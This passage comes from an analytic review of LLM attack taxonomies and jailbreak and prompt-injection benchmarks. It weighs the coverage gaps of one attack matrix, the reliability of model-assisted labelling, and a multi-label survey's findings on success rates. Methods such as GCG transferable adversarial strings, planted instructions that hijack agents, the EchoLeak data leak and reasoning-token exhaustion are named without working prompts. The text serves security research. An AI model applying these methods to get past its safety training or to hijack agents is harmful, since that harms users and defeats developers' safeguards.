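| Getting past safety training | 78* | 108* | 125* | 53* | 0 | 13 |
| Hijacking systems and tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45* | 0 |
| Extracting information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0* | 13 |
| Disrupting the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The benchmarks are HarmBench, which tests jailbreaks, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test planted instructions. Together they cover six of the 24 cells, or 25%. Excluding cells that HarmBench covers with only a few methods, they cover four, or 17%. The paper's claim that the three benchmarks have no cells in common is true of HarmBench, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells in the paper's own mapping.

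The 25% figure weights every cell equally, although one contains 125 attack types and another contains one. The benchmarks cover about 80% of the attack types. The researchers prefer to count cells because the number of types reflects how much attention a threat has received, not how dangerous it is. That is fair, but the percentage still depends on how finely they divided the matrix.

The empty bottom row is stronger evidence of a gap, because no choice of columns would fill it. These three benchmarks do not test disruption of the service, and neither do three others that the researchers checked. One published attack makes models use up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens while their answers stay correct, so a benchmark that only grades answers would not detect it.

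The cell for planted instructions that extract information has a zero and an asterisk because the taxonomy lists no attacks of this kind. Two benchmarks test for such attacks, however, and EchoLeak was one against a commercial assistant. The cell is probably empty because each type of attack can go in only one cell, and attacks that make an agent act were classified as hijacking. An empty cell can therefore result from the classification rules rather than a gap in research.

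### How reliable the matrix is

A language model classified 95% of the attack groups. The researchers checked 200 of these classifications and judged 92.0% to be correct, with a 95% confidence interval from 87.4% to 95.0%. But one of the two experts who did the checking accepted 92% of the model's choices and the other accepted 72%, so the measured accuracy depends on how strict the checker is.

The experts also independently classified 115 attacks, choosing the same cell for 86.1% and the same attack type for 70.4%. When Claude Opus 4.6 reclassified the 200 attacks, its row matched Gemini's for 94.5% of them, but its cell matched for only 80.5%. The rows are therefore more reliable than the columns. The two models' classifications differed most often over whether an attack was persuasion or obfuscation, and a reworded harmful request could plausibly be either.

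To test the extraction step, an expert read 13 papers. Gemini had found 76 of the 85 attacks in them and had invented none. The nine it missed were all little known, so the study probably undercounts rare attacks.

The papers also came from a single database of English-language research. The researchers checked the database against the reference list of an independent survey and found that it contained only eight of the 26 relevant attack papers. The taxonomy still included the techniques in the other 18, because papers in the database cited them.

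The matrix's most important limit for attacks on outputs is that it covers only attacks through the model's input interface, which excludes altered answers. The researchers made an exception for six attack types that require access to the model's internals or hardware, reasoning that these attacks happen while the model is running. They list attacks on watermarks as one of the 507 types and classify them as disruption of the service, although a chatbot still works normally after someone removes its watermark. They left out paraphrasing data to remove watermarks, which they counted among techniques that belong to training or are otherwise out of scope. The matrix is therefore useful for finding gaps in tests of language models' inputs, but the fact that it contains few output attacks is not evidence that they are rare.

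### One label or several

An alternative is to let an attack have several labels. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, a survey of 272 studies of jailbreaks and related topics. The survey first appeared in October 2025, and they later extended it to papers collected up to May 2026. It has separate taxonomies for attacks, defences and the model weaknesses that attacks exploit. Each method gets every label that applies, because labelling only its main mechanism would hide combinations.

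*Talk is (Not) Cheap* puts the strings GCG produces in one cell, obfuscation that gets past safety training. Hong and colleagues list GCG twice, as a white-box method that adds strings to a prompt and as a black-box method that estimates gradients using a substitute model. Both listings are accurate, since adversaries can use GCG directly on an open model or transfer its strings to a commercial one. A security team needs to know about both uses, because keeping a model's parameters secret prevents only the direct one.

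Giving each attack type several labels makes counting harder. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* assigns each type exactly one target, so it can report that 74% of attack types aim to get past safety training. With overlapping labels, the shares could add up to more than 100%. But a planted instruction that leaks data could then count as both hijacking and extraction, which would fill the puzzling empty cell.

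Neither approach by itself makes attack success rates comparable. Hong and colleagues tested 20 attacks and nine defences on 11 models, using 100 harmful requests. On the five models they ran themselves, attacks that search with the help of a language model seemed to do better than other groups, but this advantage reversed when they left out one method, GPTFUZZER. A category's average can therefore depend on which attacks researchers include in it.

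A low success rate can also have a cause unrelated to safety. In 20.3% of cases on the same five models, the model gave a harmful answer to the original request but not to the version rewritten by an attack. The figure was 4.2% for the six models the researchers could reach only through an API. Some of the rewritten requests were too hard for the model to understand. Success rates also varied with the automated judge and the information it received, even when the answers were identical. Hong and colleagues therefore treat two results as directly comparable only if both used the same model, attack, defence, requests and judge, with the same settings for each.
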